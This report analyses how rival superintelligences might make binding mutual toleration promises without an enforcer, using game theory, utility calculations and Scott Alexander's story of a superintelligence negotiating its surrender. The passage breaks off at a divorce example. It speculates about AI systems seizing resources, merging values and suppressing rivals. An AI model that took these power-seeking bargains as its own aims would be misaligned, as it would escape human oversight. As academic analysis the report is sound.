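# Mutual promises to tolerate rival values: how they could bind without an enforcer

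## The promise and the problem it meets

An agent that makes a toleration promise agrees to leave other agents some room to pursue their own values, but only if they have made the same promise. The proposal is for agents that want different things and have no court or government above them, where one may end up far stronger than the rest. Early on, each agent might welcome the arrangement because it could end up among the weaker ones. But once one agent is far stronger, it can take back the room it promised, and nobody can punish it. The subject draws on game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, and on speculation about superintelligence, an agent far more capable than humans at nearly every intellectual task.

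### The story and its terms

Scott Alexander's story *The Demiurge's Older Brother*, written around 2011 and reposted in 2017 on his blog, Slate Star Codex, states the idea compactly. In it, a superintelligence called 9-tsiak wakes in the core of a galaxy more than two billion years ago. A civilization on a dying planet has built it with the single goal of making a variable called A as large as possible. Within milliseconds it works out that the universe is 12.8 billion years old, that it is almost certainly not the first of its kind, and that any rival even a few days older will have an unbeatable lead in resources. Such a rival would want something other than A. 9-tsiak cannot win, but over thousands of years it could build weapons terrible enough to do the rival serious harm before losing, so it decides to negotiate its surrender in advance. Because it has nobody to negotiate with, it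 simulates the entity it most fears, the oldest superintelligence in the universe, in a sealed-off part of its own mind and bargains with that.

The simulated Older Brother is frightened too. It is assumed to be the oldest superintelligence, but it did not know this when it woke, and it spent its first milliseconds negotiating a surrender. It asks 9-tsiak to picture two star systems a thousand light years apart, with civilizations at about the same stage. A superintelligence that wakes in one system cannot tell whether the other has already produced a rival, because the news would take a thousand years to arrive. Each possible superintelligence therefore has reason to agree that whichever proves stronger will protect the other's values, as far as it can without too much inconvenience.

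9-tsiak ends up accepting three terms:

1. It will compromise with every superintelligence it meets, if that superintelligence has precommitted to the same kind of compromise with those that it meets.
2. The compromise may take either of two forms. The two may merge their values and both pursue the result (a value handshake), or the weaker may keep its own star system and do as it likes there.
3. It will spare any biological civilization that might one day build a further superintelligence. It will send no signals or probes into such systems, and it will hide any large engineering works.

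Older Brother attaches a threat to the third term. If Older Brother exists, it will destroy any superintelligence that has not promised to spare the civilization it would have come from. The story then jumps to the year 2114, where a man asks Earth's own sixty-year-old superintelligence why no aliens ever visited. It answers that older superintelligences had kept away for its sake, before Earth had built it.

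### What kind of promise this is

Binding oneself to an act does little good in bargaining unless others can see the commitment. The essay *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios*, on how future AI systems might bind themselves, defines two relevant terms. A commitment mechanism ties an agent more firmly to a future act in a way outsiders can believe, as when a driver in a game of chicken visibly throws out the steering wheel. Commitment ability is an agent's ability to make others' picture of its future conduct match its own, so an agent with sincere intentions but no means of showing them has very little of it.

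A *precommitment* fixes a future action now, so that a later change in incentives does not alter it. The stock example is Ulysses, who wants to hear the Sirens but knows that their song will make him want to steer toward them. He has his crew tie him to the mast and plug their own ears with wax. He will still want to steer toward the Sirens, but the rope will stop him. A superintelligence that has won is in a harder position than Ulysses, because it has no one to restrain it and can probably escape any restraint.

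Sometimes committing to a single act is useless, and an agent has to commit to a rule that makes its act depend on what the other side does. Schelling (1980) worked through small games of this sort in *The Strategy of Conflict*, a study of bargaining first published in 1960. A *conditional commitment*, as meant here, goes further because its content depends on what the other party has committed to. The toleration promise needs this form because, by the time the stronger agent has to decide, the weaker one may never have been in a position to suppress anybody, so the stronger agent can judge only what its rival had bound itself to do.

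A promise is different from a prediction, though the two are easy to confuse. A superintelligence that says it will probably leave small rivals alone, because crushing them is more trouble than it is worth, has only predicted its own behavior. If crushing them becomes easy, the prediction fails, but the superintelligence has broken no promise. According to Schelling, a promise is necessary whenever an agreement leaves some incentive to cheat, and so whenever an honest prediction would be discouraging.

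Like a promise, a threat binds the speaker to do something it would rather not do. But a threatener wants a commitment from which its adversary cannot release it, whereas the party that receives a promise can release the promiser. A threatener also has to follow through only if the threat fails, while a promiser has to follow through whenever the promise works.

A toleration promise differs from a hand-to-hand swap of caps, where neither person lets go first and no promise is needed. The trouble starts when one side delivers later. David Hume described this problem in the eighteenth century with two farmers, one whose corn is ripe today and one whose corn will be ripe tomorrow. Each would gain from the other's help, but neither trusts the other to return it, so neither helps and both lose their harvests. The toleration promise is more lopsided, because both agents give their word but only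 the winner ever has to deliver, and by then the loser has nothing left to withhold.

### What toleration means here

Tolerating something implies disliking it. Rainer Forst, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Toleration*, treats an objection to the thing tolerated as part of the concept, because without one we have indifference or approval instead. Here the objection need not be moral. To an agent that wants only A, a star system that someone uses for anything else is a waste. Under the promise, the agent must let its rival pursue other values within the agreed limits, but it doesn't have to share those values or find anything good in them.

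Philosophers disagree about whether toleration requires power. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines it as deliberately refraining from negating something that one judges negatively and has the power to negate. Forst drops the requirement of power, since he thinks a powerless minority can also be tolerant if it holds that it would not suppress others even if it could. His definition fits agents when they make the promise, because each is promising how it would use power that it may never have. The stricter definition applies later, when one of them has gained that power and has to keep its promise.

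Forst also describes a form of toleration close to the one at issue. In this "coexistence conception", groups of roughly equal strength put up with each other because each prefers this to fighting. His example is the Peace of Augsburg of 1555, a settlement between Catholics and Lutherans in the Holy Roman Empire. But when the balance of power shifts, the stronger group may see no further reason to be tolerant, and a toleration promise has to bind it even then.

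### The game underneath

The standard model for this situation is the Prisoner's Dilemma, which Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher drew attention to at the Rand Corporation in 1950. Steven Kuhn describes it in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* (1997). In the usual version, a prosecutor offers two prisoners a deal under which each does better by confessing, whatever the other does, but both do better if both stay silent than if both confess. Here the agents are A and B, "tolerate" replaces silence, and "suppress" replaces confession. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's.

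| | B tolerates | B suppresses |
|---|---|---|
| **A tolerates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **A suppresses** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Only the stronger agent in the story can suppress anyone, so each row and column is best read as a policy for what an agent will do if it turns out to be the stronger one. The payoffs are then what the agent can expect before it knows whether it is.

If B tolerates, A gets 2 by tolerating and 3 by suppressing. If B suppresses, A gets 0 by tolerating and 1 by suppressing. A gets 1 more by suppressing in either case, so in game theory terms, suppression strictly dominates toleration. B faces the same payoffs, so both suppress and get 1 each, although they would get 2 each if both tolerated. In the table, tolerating always lowers an agent's own payoff by 1 and raises the other's by 2.

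The argument is hard to escape because it rests on few assumptions. As Kuhn points out, each player needs to know only its own payoffs. A better forecast of the rival does not help, because the same act is best whatever the rival does. Moving in turn does not help either, because the second mover prefers 3 to 2 and the first mover can foresee this, which is the same problem that ruined Hume's farmers. Schelling concludes that players in a game with this structure must either trust each other or be able to make enforceable promises, and that if they have to move at the same time, both need to be able to make such promises.

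In the toleration promise, "I will suppress you if you have not promised, and I will tolerate you if you have", only the second half needs binding. The first half is believable without any special device because the agent would do that anyway in this game. Older Brother's threat over the third term is different because, as 9-tsiak says in the story, once Older Brother exists it gains nothing by punishing anyone for what they would have done to its creators.

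### Why repetition and courts do not help

People and firms often get out of Prisoner's Dilemmas by dealing with each other repeatedly. In the early 1980s the political scientist Robert Axelrod invited game theorists to submit computer programs that would play the game against one another hundreds of times. Tit for Tat, a program that cooperates in the first round and then copies whatever its opponent did last, won his first tournament. It also won the second, whose entrants had all seen the results of the first.

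The payoffs above show how repetition can give each agent a reason to keep tolerating. Let *p* be the probability of another round, and suppose that each agent tolerates until the other suppresses, then suppresses forever. An agent that keeps tolerating has an expected total of 2/(1 − *p*). One that suppresses now gets 3 at once and 1 in each later round, for an expected total of 3 + *p*/(1 − *p*). Tolerating does at least as well when *p* is at least one half, meaning the agents have at least an even chance of meeting again.

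But the calculation relies on the victim surviving to hit back. If suppression is permanent, there is no later retaliation to fear, and no value of *p* will deter an agent that expects to win outright and never meet another of its own strength. A foreseeable end can also undermine restraint in earlier rounds. In the last round there is no future to protect, so both sides suppress. Knowing this, they have no reason to hold back in the round before, and the same reasoning applies all the way back to the first. Kuhn notes that people do not behave like this in practice. In long games of fixed length, they play much as they do in open-ended ones until the final few rounds. This offers little reassurance here, because an agent about to win decisively knows that it is in the final round.

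Schelling suggests that parties who will deal only once divide the deal into small steps. If two people each agree to give a million dollars to the Red Cross provided the other does, they can pay in small installments, so that neither ever risks more than one installment. Rivals of similar strength could cede territory to each other in the same way. The method fails when one rival can seize all the remaining territory at once.

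The other familiar remedy is a court. Textbooks list the right to be sued among a corporation's privileges. Schelling explains this right as the power to make a promise, without which nobody would lend the corporation money. Without that power, even two parties who both want a binding promise may fail to find one. His example is a kidnapper who would like to release his prisoner and a prisoner who would gladly swear to keep quiet. States often have the same problem. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* cites standard theories of international relations which hold that, even when all the nations involved would prefer peace, wars are hard to avoid indefinitely, mainly because peace agreements have no reliable commitment mechanism. Meanwhile, the nations keep paying for arms races and for monitoring each other. Agents facing an outright winner are worse off than states, because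 no court can overrule a side that has won for good.

A toleration promise therefore needs four things to work without a next round or a judge. First, each side must expect to gain by it when they make the promise. Second, its condition must be well defined, which is difficult. The wording that 9-tsiak accepts can be read as a promise to compromise only with agents that will compromise with everybody. On that reading, two agents that had both made this promise would each fail the other's test, since neither would compromise with everybody. Third, each agent needs a way to check that the other has really promised. Schelling observed that fulfillment is often invisible, as when a voter sells his vote in a secret ballot, and here the agents must judge the promise before either has fulfilled it. Fourth, the winner needs a reason to keep its word once the loser can do nothing about it, because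 otherwise the loser had no grounds for believing the promise.

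## What each side gains from toleration

The Prisoner's Dilemma assumes that both agents prefer mutual toleration to a winner-takes-all contest. Whether they do depends on their odds of winning and on what they value.

In an example devised and calculated for this report, two agents compete for a fixed stock of resources, whose total is set to 1. An agent wins with probability *p*. The winner takes everything unless the two have promised to tolerate each other, in which case the loser keeps a share *s* and the winner gets the rest. The share *s* is usually one tenth in the calculations below.

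### How much an agent wants more

The simplest agent has linear utility, meaning that twice the resources are exactly twice as good. Without the promise it expects *p*. With the promise it gets 1 − *s* if it wins and *s* if it loses, so it expects

*p*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *p*)*s* = *p* + *s*(1 − 2*p*).

At even odds the last term is zero, and the agent is indifferent to promising. If it has a 60% chance of winning, the promise lowers its expectation from 0.60 to 0.58 and raises its rival's from 0.40 to 0.42. Two linear agents can therefore never both gain from dividing the same stock. A commenter called aphyer made this objection under *The Demiurge’s Older Brother*. An agent that values every paperclip equally would prefer a 50.001% chance of a universe full of them to the certainty of half a universe.

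Other agents value each further unit less the more they already have. The table compares three kinds of agent at even odds with *s* = 0.1, and its last column gives the highest chance of winning at which each agent still has no reason to refuse.

| Utility of a share *x* | Without the promise | With the promise | Highest acceptable *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| √*x* (diminishing returns) | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
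| *x* (linear) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| *x*² (increasing returns) | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.05 |

The square-root agent gains because the first tenth of the resources is worth 0.32 to it and the last tenth only 0.05, so under the promise it gives up little if it wins and gets much more if it loses. Reducing the loser's share makes the promise acceptable to agents that are more likely to win. If the loser keeps only 1%, a square-root agent agrees when its chance of winning, *p*, is no more than about 0.95.

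Agents with increasing returns to resources would rather gamble for all of them than split them. *Gains from Trade through Compromise* (Tomasik 2013) describes an agent that values a happy brain by the square of its size. It would prefer a 50% chance of getting all the matter within reach to the certainty of getting half. Tomasik thinks such agents are rare but doesn't rule them out.

Linear agents may not be rare. *Convergence and Compromise*, an essay from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, suggests two reasons why they could become more common. Reflection with the help of superintelligence might lead people to views on which value grows in proportion to resources. Enormous wealth would also satisfy the wants that are easily met, so people would turn to those that take far more resources to satisfy. If this is right, the square root describes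 present-day humans better than the parties who would make the promise.

Both sides can gain even if only one has diminishing returns. Tomasik compares this to ordinary insurance, where the customer minds the risk but the insurer hardly does. Suppose an agent with linear utility has a 60% chance of winning, and a rival with square-root utility has a 40% chance. The linear agent would refuse a promise that gave the loser the same share whoever won. But if it gets 20% when it loses and gives its rival 10% when it wins, its expected utility rises from 0.60 to 0.62, and the rival's rises from 0.40 to about 0.55.

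### What a fight would destroy

The discussion so far has assumed that the winner loses nothing by fighting. Slate Star Codex's *The Hour I First Believed*, a 2018 post about bargains between superintelligences, lists drawbacks of a war between two of them besides the risk of losing. Both would spend resources on weapons, and the winner might end up too weak to resist a third party. The loser might also destroy a great deal before its defeat, perhaps even the universe.

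Suppose a fight would destroy a fraction *c* of the resources and the promise makes the fight unnecessary. Without the promise, the linear agent now expects *p*(1 − *c*). It accepts the promise if *p* + *s*(1 − 2*p*) is larger, which for a favourite means that *s* must be below *pc*/(2*p* − 1). If *c* is one tenth, a 60% favourite would leave the loser up to 30%, and an 80% favourite up to about 13%. This limit falls toward *c* as *p* approaches 1 but never goes below it, so a linear agent will concede at least as much as the fight would have destroyed.

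This is a simple case of the argument in Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). He shows that under very broad conditions there are settlements both states would prefer to war, because fighting harms both. Rational states might still fight for two main reasons. Leaders know things about their own strength that others don't, and have reason to exaggerate it. One side may also have an incentive to break the deal later.

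Overconfidence is more likely to prevent some bargains than others. Two square-root agents would both accept a promise with *s* = 0.1 even if each believed it had an 85% chance of winning, which can't be true of both. Two linear agents would both refuse if each believed it had a 60% chance of winning, unless fighting itself did enough harm.

*c* depends on how much harm the weaker agent can do, which is why 9-tsiak planned its terrible weapons. If the opponent can win without suffering damage, *c* is zero and linear agents again gain nothing from toleration.

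### Minding what the rival does

The agents above care only about their own holdings. Suppose an agent also loses *d* units of utility for every unit its rival holds. With linear utility and no destruction, the promise then changes its expected utility by *s*(1 − 2*p*)(1 + *d*). At even odds this is still zero, however large *d* is. The rival gains a tenth when the agent wins and loses a tenth when it doesn't, so the rival's expected holdings don't change. A square-root agent with the same proportional dislike still gains the full 0.13 at even odds.

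Dislike does reduce how much an agent loses from destruction. At even odds, the destruction lowers the linear agent's expected utility by *c*(1 − *d*)/2. If *d* is 1, the agent hates its rival having a star as much as it likes having one itself, so it gains nothing by sparing stars from a war. If *d* is larger, it would prefer some of them destroyed.

The result is different when an agent finds any amount of the forbidden thing intolerable. Suppose its utility is 1 if the thing happens nowhere and 0 if it happens anywhere, and its rival would do the thing in any territory the rival held. Fighting gives the agent a probability *p* of complete success. Under the promise, the rival holds some territory whoever wins, so the agent is certain to fail and refuses the promise however poor its chance of winning. A much milder aversion can also lead to refusal. If the square-root agent suffers a fixed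 loss as soon as its rival holds any territory, then at even odds it refuses once that loss exceeds about 26% of the value of owning everything.

The bargain depends on whether an agent values reducing what it opposes even when some remains, as an agent with maximizing values does and one with forbidding values does not. If an agent's rule is that there must be no slavery anywhere, confining slavery to a tenth of the universe does nothing to satisfy it. But many people who find slavery abhorrent would still much prefer less of it to more, so their dislike is better treated as proportional to the amount of slavery.

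A prohibitive agent might accept a narrower promise, under which the rival keeps its share but gives up the forbidden act there. Tomasik imagines factions that want to run computations containing processes that suffer. Those who want to prevent suffering could give these factions stars and planets if they agree to use methods that avoid suffering but need slightly more resources. This works when the forbidden act is incidental to what the rival wants, but a share without the act is worthless to a rival whose whole purpose is that act. Tomasik also notes that offering people money for the violation of a sacred value seems to make them less willing to compromise, though they are more willing to give up one sacred value in return for another.

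Fearon also considers whether some disputes may have no middle ground, such as those over abortion or which prince should sit on a throne. He finds this a weaker explanation for war, because states can usually add side payments, link the dispute to another issue, take turns or draw lots. Powell (2006) argues that acceptable bargains exist even when the issue is indivisible, and that the real obstacle is commitment. For a prohibitive agent, drawing lots at odds of *p* would offer the same chance as war of a universe free of the forbidden thing, without the fighting. But the loser of the draw would keep nothing, so the two sides would be agreeing on how to surrender rather than tolerating each other.

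### When values can share resources

Dividing a fixed stock is the least favourable case for a bargain, because whatever one agent holds is lost to the other. But agents with different values often want different things, so both can gain by their own standards. In *Moral Trade*, Ord compares this to two children who each prefer the other's packed lunch.

Tomasik's main example involves two movements racing to control the first artificial general intelligence, which would let the winner impose its values on the future. Deep ecologists want to preserve wild ecosystems as they are, while animal welfarists want to reduce the suffering in them, even if most wild habitats disappear. Each has a 50% chance of winning and values victory at 100 and defeat at 0, so each expects 50. The welfarists could instead propose to remove 60% of the suffering animals, starting with those the ecologists care about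 least, such as insects that larger animals don't depend on. They would keep some of every species and add robot animals or simulations that don't suffer. If the ecologists found this about 60% as good as winning, both sides would get 60 for certain. The numbers are invented, but in many disagreements each side can grant what the other wants most while giving up little of what it wants itself.

Tomasik's argument also doesn't require either side to care about the other's values. He expects the terms to follow each side's chance of winning, even though this offends ordinary ideas of fairness, because a side that gets less than it could expect from fighting will fight. He also accepts that risk-neutral agents with mutually exclusive goals are not strictly better off compromising, which matches the linear row of the table. But linear agents may still gain from trade if they need different resources.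 For example, agents that want paperclips need planets with iron and carbon, while agents that want to run simulations of happy minds need stars for energy, so both would gain from swapping planets for stars.

Sometimes the same resources can serve both sides. In Forethought's example, a group that values bliss and a group that values wisdom might create a society of beings that are both very blissful and very wise. In the worked example, suppose that using everything for the mixture is 80% as good for each linear agent as having everything to itself. Each then prefers the mixture to a fight as long as its chance of winning is below 80%. Forethought doubts this will help much when each side has a very particular idea of the best use of resources. It adds that similar values can be harder to reconcile than distant ones. Two people who both care about worship but follow different gods may have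 less to trade with each other than either has with an environmentalist.

Compromise seems rarer than it should be if both sides gain so much from it. Two evenly matched bull seals could avoid injury by dividing a harem of 100 cows equally, but they fight. Charities on opposite sides of the gun control debate could redirect offsetting parts of their spending to a cause both support, as Toby Ord proposed in 2008, but Tomasik knows of no organisation that arranges this. He tentatively suggests that estimating the odds may be harder than fighting, and that each side may overrate its own effectiveness. Superintelligences might be much better at estimating odds, but that would not reconcile incompatible goals. Tomasik's case also depends on clear and robust ways to make and keep deals, which he expects to be hard to find once one faction controls everything.

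### Dividing, leaving alone or merging

The worked example doesn't specify what the loser's share consists of. The factions could divide territory in advance. Tomasik thinks the easiest time to do this is before anyone sends out self-replicating probes, because later negotiations would be extremely slow. If representatives from across the Virgo Supercluster, a group of galaxies 110 million light-years wide, met at its centre, one round of talks would take about 110 million years. The factions could instead agree on a single mixture of their goals and send it everywhere, so that no faction could cheat by settling more than its share. Either plan requires goals to stay stable for billions of years, and Tomasik doubts that complex, learning systems can do this.

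Non-interference demands less, because the weaker agent keeps only what it already has, like the single star system in the story. The winner gives up very little, but the benefit to the weaker agent may be tiny too. One star among 100 billion is worth only about 0.000003 to the square-root agent. Non-interference is therefore valuable mainly to agents that need little, such as a civilization that wants to go on living at home. The story also requires the winner to hold back only when that isn't too inconvenient, which makes *s* uncertain. If the winner badly wants that star, the loser may get nothing.

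In a value handshake, the agents merge instead of separating. In *The Hour I First Believed*, an AI that humans built to make paperclips meets an AI from the Andromeda Galaxy built to make thumbtacks. If both agree that the first has a 60% chance of winning a war, they can rewrite themselves as a single agent that makes paperclips and thumbtacks in a 60–40 mix. According to Slate Star Codex, a merger has two advantages over a partition. The merged agent can put each resource to its best use without trading, and it presents a united front to third parties. A merger also lets the parties pursue mixed purposes like the blissful and wise society. But each party stops existing as a separate agent, so it has no territory to fall back on if the merged agent turns out differently than expected.

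### Why a fixed average of goals is not enough

A merged agent that adds up the two sets of goals with fixed weights may not divide resources in proportion to those weights, even in the paperclip case. If paperclips and thumbtacks take the same amount of metal, an agent that maximizes 0.6 times the number of paperclips plus 0.4 times the number of thumbtacks will make only paperclips, because each unit of metal adds more to the total as a paperclip. With square-root utilities, the same weights lead to a split of about 69–31. If the parties want 60–40, they have to specify that division or choose weights that produce it.

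Parties who hold different beliefs face a deeper problem. In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, Critch (2017) considers two players who build a machine to act for both of them. They want its policy to be Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy would be better for one player without being worse for the other. Following a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi, the machine would maximize a fixed weighted sum of their utilities. Critch shows that this approach can fail to be Pareto optimal when the players disagree about the facts.

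In his example, a robot will divide a cake between Alice and Bob. Each gets a utility of 30 from a whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will look red to the robot's sensors, and Bob is 90% sure that it will look green. Halving the cake would give each a utility of 20. If the robot instead gives the whole cake to Alice when it sees red and to Bob when it sees green, they are in effect betting on the color, and each expects a utility of 0.9 × 30 = 27.

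No fixed weighting can produce that bet. Let *r* be the weight on Alice's utility and 1 − *r* the weight on Bob's. Giving Alice the cake scores 30*r*, giving it to Bob scores 30(1 − *r*), and halving it scores 20. So whatever colour the robot sees, it gives Alice the whole cake if *r* is above two thirds, gives it to Bob if *r* is below one third, and halves it in between. If *r* is exactly one third or two thirds, two options tie and the robot can choose either, but one of the players still expects no more than 20.

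Critch proves that a Pareto optimal machine must evaluate each player's prospects using that player's own beliefs. It must also multiply each player's weight by the probability that player assigned to what the machine observes. If Alice and Bob start with equal weights and the machine sees red, the weights shift to 90–10 and Alice gets the cake. If both had assigned red the same probability, their weights would have changed by the same factor, and Harsanyi's fixed-weight sum would have been correct.

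By this result, both parties to a toleration promise can expect more from a merger that lets them bet on their beliefs, but the party that predicts badly may lose weight in the merger's decisions, and in the cake example the loser of the bet gets nothing. Agents that want a guaranteed minimum would have to add it to the deal separately, and linear agents might find that it gives up too much expected value. Critch also points out that a Pareto optimal deal isn't necessarily acceptable, since a machine that serves only one player can be Pareto optimal. His proof assumes that the players know each other's beliefs and still disagree. He leaves open how to stop them from misreporting their beliefs or overstating how well they would do without a deal.

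### Why the bargain has to come early

All of these gains depend on when the agents agree. Once an agent is certain to win, a square-root utility function gives it no reason to offer anything. Leaving the loser a tenth would lower the winner's utility by 0.05 without giving it any insurance in return. Its only other reason to make an offer could be to avoid losses from fighting, and that reason disappears if the loser can no longer fight back.

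Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) illustrates the gains with an example of two great powers, the United States and China. Unless they first agree to share, one of them will gain a lead large enough to take almost everything. The winner would control 10,000 units of resources and the loser 1. Each power values every tenfold increase equally, so going from 10 units to 100 is as good as going from 100 to 1,000. If each is equally likely to win, the gamble is worth as much to each as a guaranteed 100 units, while an equal split would give each 5,000.

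Forethought measures the gain from a deal by what remains after each side has received just enough to make the deal as good as gambling on victory. If *p* is the chance that the United States wins, the remainder is 10,000 − 10^(4*p*) − 10^(4(1 − *p*)). This is 98% of the resources at even odds, 60% when one side has a 90% chance of winning, and 9% at 99%. Both sides prefer an equal split to the gamble while *p* is between about 0.08 and 0.92. Outside that range, some deal is still acceptable to both sides as long as the outcome is uncertain, but its terms become very unequal. At 99%, the favourite would demand at least 91% of the resources. These figures depend on the assumed utilities, and two powers whose utility is linear in resources would have almost nothing to gain at any odds.

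Forethought argues that delay shrinks the expected gain from any starting point, so even a side that is behind has reason not to wait for its luck to turn. If both sides reason well from the same evidence, today's *p* is their best estimate of tomorrow's. A shift toward even odds raises the gain by less than an equal shift away lowers it. With the formula above, a deal at 80% saves about 84% of the resources. If the odds are equally likely to move to 70% or 90%, the expected gain after waiting is about 77%. The leader may still want to hold out for better terms, but the weaker side can offer it part of what the delay would waste.

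Agreeing early might also produce fairer terms. Forethought compares this to the veil of ignorance, a thought experiment in which people choose the rules of a society before learning their place in it. Agents who don't know whether they will win have reason to care how the loser fares. Once they know the result, the terms depend more on what each could get without a deal. The comparison is imperfect because rival powers usually know something about their chances.

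The parties still have good reasons to wait. They may not yet understand what they are giving up. Forethought recalls that the Russian government gave citizens vouchers for shares of national wealth in the 1990s, and most people sold them almost immediately for trivial sums. A party that simply loses its gamble has no complaint, but it might also discover that it had reasoned badly when it signed. The technology for monitoring and enforcing such agreements would also be new and largely untested.

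Forethought suggests limiting how much anyone can commit, perhaps to 10% of their eventual claim, and allowing an agreed AI model to cancel deals that were clearly unwise when the parties made them. A toleration promise with a small *s* already has something like the first safeguard, because it limits what the winner can lose. The second safeguard is riskier for this kind of promise, because the winner will want to cancel and may also control the model that decides.

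Another option is to agree for a limited period, such as 20 years, and then negotiate again. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 provided for a review after 30 years, partly because its signatories didn't know how valuable the continent's resources would prove. But if one side is stronger by the time of the review, the new terms will reflect its lead, and the weaker side will lose much of the insurance the original agreement gave it. Both sides can foresee this, so they may start competing for the stronger position as the date approaches.

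## How one promise can depend on another

Suppose A promises to tolerate B if B tolerates A, and B makes the same promise in return. Each has promised to match what the other does, so they keep their word if both tolerate, but also if both suppress. The two promises exclude only the outcomes in which one agent tolerates and the other suppresses, so the agents could still end up with either 2 each or 1 each.

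Other pairs of promises cannot both be kept. Suppose A still promises to match, but B promises to mismatch, so that it suppresses an agent that tolerates it and tolerates an agent that suppresses it. A bully might behave this way. If A and B do the same thing, B has broken its promise, and if they do different things, A has broken its promise.

*A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) gives both of these examples and adds one in which two identical promises conflict. Two retailers each advertise a product at $500 and promise to undercut any competitor's price by $50. Each price would have to be $50 lower than the other, which is impossible. If the retailers took turns cutting prices to keep their promises, they would never finish.

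Promises to match a competitor's price avoid this contradiction. Kalai and colleagues cite work from 1986 showing that such promises can make charging the monopoly price a dominant strategy for every seller. A seller has little to gain from a price cut that its rivals will match at once. Buyers, who are not parties to these promises, pay the higher price.

### Smith's objection

Philosophers met the same problem in ethics, where David Gauthier had argued that it is rational to become a "constrained maximizer", an agent disposed to cooperate with others of the same disposition. Smith (1991), in *Deriving Morality from Rationality*, objected that two agents with mutually conditional intentions may not have decided on any action. A intends to tolerate B if B will tolerate A, so A needs to know what B will do. But B's intention depends in the same way on what A will do. Both may be sincere and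 know exactly what the other intends, yet neither has a reason to expect toleration rather than suppression.

The difficulty disappears if one of the agents follows an unconditional rule, such as always tolerating or always suppressing, because a conditional agent then knows how to respond. In *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, Franssen makes a related criticism. He argues that Gauthier's case may hold only for a single agent entering a population of simple rule-followers, and that two rational agents who confront each other need a separate analysis.

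*No Place to Hide* (1996) calls the difficulty Gauthier's coherence problem and discusses solutions by Richmond Campbell and Peter Danielson. One possible answer is to make the condition refer to the other agent's disposition, which is already settled before either agent acts. In MacIntosh's summary of the theory in *Two Gauthiers?*, for example, Gauthier's agents act morally toward those who are "similarly disposed". This helps only if the disposition includes a definite act toward agents that share it. If it contains only "tolerate whoever will tolerate me", two agents can each know that the other has it and still be unable to work out whether to tolerate each other.

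In *Artificial Morality*, Danielson approached the question through programs. He built moral robots that did better than amoral competitors in a tournament of games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken, and he promoted communicating, testing and copying principles. Copying suggests a way out of the circle. If A's principle is to tolerate anyone who runs on an exact copy of that principle, and A finds that B does, A can tolerate B without first predicting what B will do.

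### Ranking the promises

The game theorist Nigel Howard had tried to avoid the circle in 1971 by arranging promises in levels, in what he called *metagames*. At the lowest level, an agent picks an act. One level up, it picks a rule for responding to the other agent's act, and at each further level it picks a rule for responding to the other's rule on the level below. No rule refers to another on its own level, so the rules cannot form a circle.

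The toleration game needs only two levels above the acts. A picks one of four rules: always tolerate, always suppress, match or mismatch. B's rule sets a response to each of A's four rules, so B has 16 rules to choose from. Suppose A picks "match", and B's rule is to tolerate A if A picks "match" and suppress it otherwise. B then tolerates, A matches, and both get 2. If A switched to any other rule, B would suppress it. A would then get 1 under "always suppress", and 0 under "always tolerate" or "mismatch" because it would still tolerate B. B cannot gain by switching either, because A copies whatever B does. The rules therefore form a *Nash equilibrium*, in which no player can do better by changing only its own strategy.

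One level further up the hierarchy, however, A would have 65,536 rules to choose from. Kalai and colleagues suspect that this complexity is why Howard's model found few applications. The model also suits a toleration promise badly, because such a promise protects only those who have made the same promise, and in Howard's hierarchy no promise can refer to another on its own level. In the example, A and B make different promises: A promises to match an act, and B promises to reward a rule.

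Bastianello and Ismail (2021), in *Conditional strategy equilibrium*, keep the condition on acts and add a rule for promises that fit several outcomes or none. In their example, two people say things like "I go on vacation if you go". If the promises fit only one outcome, the players get it. If they fit several, the players get the one that is better for everybody, if there is one, so two promises to match would lead to mutual toleration. Anything else counts as a disagreement, which in the main version of the model gives every player the worst payoff in the game. Bastianello and Ismail prove that in two-player games, any outcome that gives both players at least as much as they could secure for themselves can then be an equilibrium.

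But somebody has to impose the penalty. If A promises to match and B to mismatch, both are supposed to get 0, but no combination of tolerating and suppressing gives them both 0. Bastianello and Ismail suggest that the players could submit their strategies to a computer or a trusted third party, or share an understanding of what to do when they disagree, such as tossing a coin. Rival superintelligences have no third party, and they could share an understanding only if they had already made an agreement. The penalty also supports too many outcomes. With four or more players, it can make any outcome an equilibrium, because the players' strategies can ensure that anyone who deviates alone causes a disagreement and gets the worst payoff.

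### Promising through a device

Kalai and colleagues solve the problem by making each promise depend on the other agent's *commitment device* rather than on the act it produces. A commitment device is anything, such as a delegate, a contract or a program, that determines an agent's action by a fixed rule. Program equilibrium, in which programs read each other's code before acting, is one version of the idea.

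Let *D*₁ be the set of devices available to A and *D*₂ the set available to B. A *response function* *R* takes each pair of devices (*d*₁, *d*₂) and returns one act for A and one for B. The two sets and the function together make up a *device space*. For a fixed *d*₁, *R* gives A's act against each of B's devices. The agents play a new game in which they choose devices, *R* turns their choices into acts, and the acts have the same payoffs as in the original game.

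This removes the circle because a function has exactly one value for each pair of devices. In *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency*, a 2007 draft of the same paper, Kalai and colleagues compare this to John Harsanyi's 1967 shortcut. Harsanyi gave every player a single "type" to avoid an endless hierarchy of what each player knows about the other's knowledge.

The vow to undercut any competitor by $50 does not qualify as a device, because it sets no definite price when both retailers advertise it. They can repair it by each advertising a posted price and a rule that sets the price they charge based on the other's posted price. If both post $500 and promise to charge $50 less than the other's posted price, both charge $450. A newspaper or legal authority would check that the advertisements always lead to definite prices.

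The main example is a divorce. Each spouse can be cooperative or aggressive, and the payoffs are those of a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each may hire a tough or a flexible lawyer, and the lawyers know each other's type. A tough lawyer is always aggressive. A flexible lawyer cooperates with another flexible lawyer and is aggressive toward everyone else. A spouse can also choose to cooperate or be aggressive without hiring a lawyer. In the table, "tolerate" replaces cooperating and "suppress" replaces being aggressive. The payoffs are those of the toleration game, with A's payoff listed first.

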